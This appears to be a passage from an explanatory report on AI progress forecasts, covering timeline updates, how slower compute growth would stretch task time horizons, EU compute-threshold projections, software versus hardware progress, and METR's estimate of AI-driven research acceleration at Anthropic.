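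During 2026 the dates moved earlier again, though not because of new computing figures. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought, every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three methods gave similar dates. The model's computing inputs had not changed since December, although Halstead had come to expect higher spending.

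In November the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The most important new evidence was a report from METR on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

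Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They still expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would hold progress back unless automation made up for it.

### Task length if computing growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the time horizon directly to computing power. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to that of experimental compute. If companies divide their computing power between training and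 experiments in fixed proportions, it follows that

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here a growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm, and c is a constant. In OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, computing and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. If computing growth fell from 4× to 2× a year, the time horizon would take twice as long to double.

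Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. Reaching 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

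The model also predicts a straight line between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon for models that use the same algorithms. The team tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, estimating most time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, or 95% after a correction for models whose size and amount of training data were poorly matched. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

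Two families provide little evidence, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. The historical data can't settle the question either, because computing power, staff, research budgets and the time horizon all grew steadily. If human researchers do the work, adding staff to the model changes the result only slightly. Halving the growth rate of computing power would then slow the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. However, the main model assumes that extra researchers, human or AI, can't make up for a shortage of computing power, which many forecasters dispute.

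### How many models will pass regulatory thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
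|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

In the median scenario, the largest training runs keep growing at their past rate of 4.6× a year. This gives about 30 models by the start of 2027, compared with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. The scenarios also differ in how many models developers release and how many come close to the largest, so slower computing growth explains only part of the gap between 61 and 235.

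Slower growth in training compute would delay the point at which many models pass a fixed threshold, but would not prevent it. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.6× a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach about 5 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030. At 2.5× a year, it would reach 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and a model trained with 1/300 as much compute would still pass 10^26. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold.

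Raising the threshold would leave more capable models below it, and better algorithms add to this effect by letting developers do more with the same computation. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a model trained just below a fixed threshold in 2030 would match one that needed about 240 times as much computation in 2025.

### Whether software makes hardware less important

Suppose some ability is forecast to require 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training runs. The number of years until training runs reach that level is ln(1,000) / ln(g), where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The table gives the result under three assumptions about software.

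| Growth in computing power per year | No software progress | Software improves 3× a year regardless | Software improves as fast as computing power grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×, as for training compute | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.5×, as for chip sales | 7.5 years | 3.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.41×, as under Moore's law | 20 years | 4.8 years | 10 years |

Without software progress, slowing the growth of computing power from 5× a year to the pace of Moore's law adds almost 16 years to the forecast. If software keeps improving 3× a year regardless of hardware, the slowdown adds only about two years. People who consider hardware trends less decisive are assuming this case, shown in the middle column. The last column assumes that software research needs computing power, so a hardware slowdown also slows software, and the delay is about eight years.

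The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than hardware can explain. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Hardware price-performance improves 1.49× a year, which accounts for about a sixth of the decline on a log scale. But Epoch's estimate covers the cost of repeating something AI can already do, often with a smaller model that developers built with the help of a larger one, not the computation a new ability requires. For new abilities, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

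The counter-argument is that developers find better algorithms by running experiments. Dean expected the leading company of 2027 to use 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 5% to 10% to run its AI researchers. Such a company could have a huge number of AI researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas.

Computing growth matters less to AI forecasts if researchers' labor can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labor an exponent of 0.67 in research production and computing power an exponent of 0.33. With those exponents, ten times as much labor and no additional chips would raise research input by a factor of 10^0.67, or about 4.7. If each idea needed a fixed amount of computing power for testing, extra labor would soon add nothing. The exponents are based on human researchers, so they may not hold if AI increases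 the supply of labor a thousandfold.

### Faster progress in 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, or 10× a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, down from the long-run seven months. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one month of work, about 167 hours, around September 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's spending forecasts begins after that date, so it could delay only time horizons longer than a month.

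The speed-up is hard to reconcile with the time horizon and computing power still growing at the same rate, which would require leading developers' computing power to grow 10× a year. Training compute has grown about 5× a year. Anthropic's spending has grown about 4× a year, enough to buy about 6× as much computing power each year if price-performance improves 1.49× annually. Either something besides computing power contributed to the speed-up, or the ratio between the two growth rates has changed.

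Progress may still need more chips despite this finding. One explanation for the finding, which Kokotajlo favored in December 2025, is that companies began putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. The computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than the total only until it makes up most of the training. Progress would then return toward its earlier pace.

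Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. METR's time horizon covers mostly such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on other tasks. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends on this kind of judgment, a long time horizon in programming could overstate how far AI can replace researchers.

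METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3× to 3×, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a log scale, AI contributed a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8) and everything else about 1.15. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the estimate separates AI's contribution from that of more chips.

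The comparison also assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly. Anthropic's earlier progress depended on that growth, which continued while AI sped up the research. Nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does much of the research but the supply of chips stops growing.

Even forecasters who expect AI to take over research soon think computing power would still matter. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies limit the share of their computing power they use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% for this. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.
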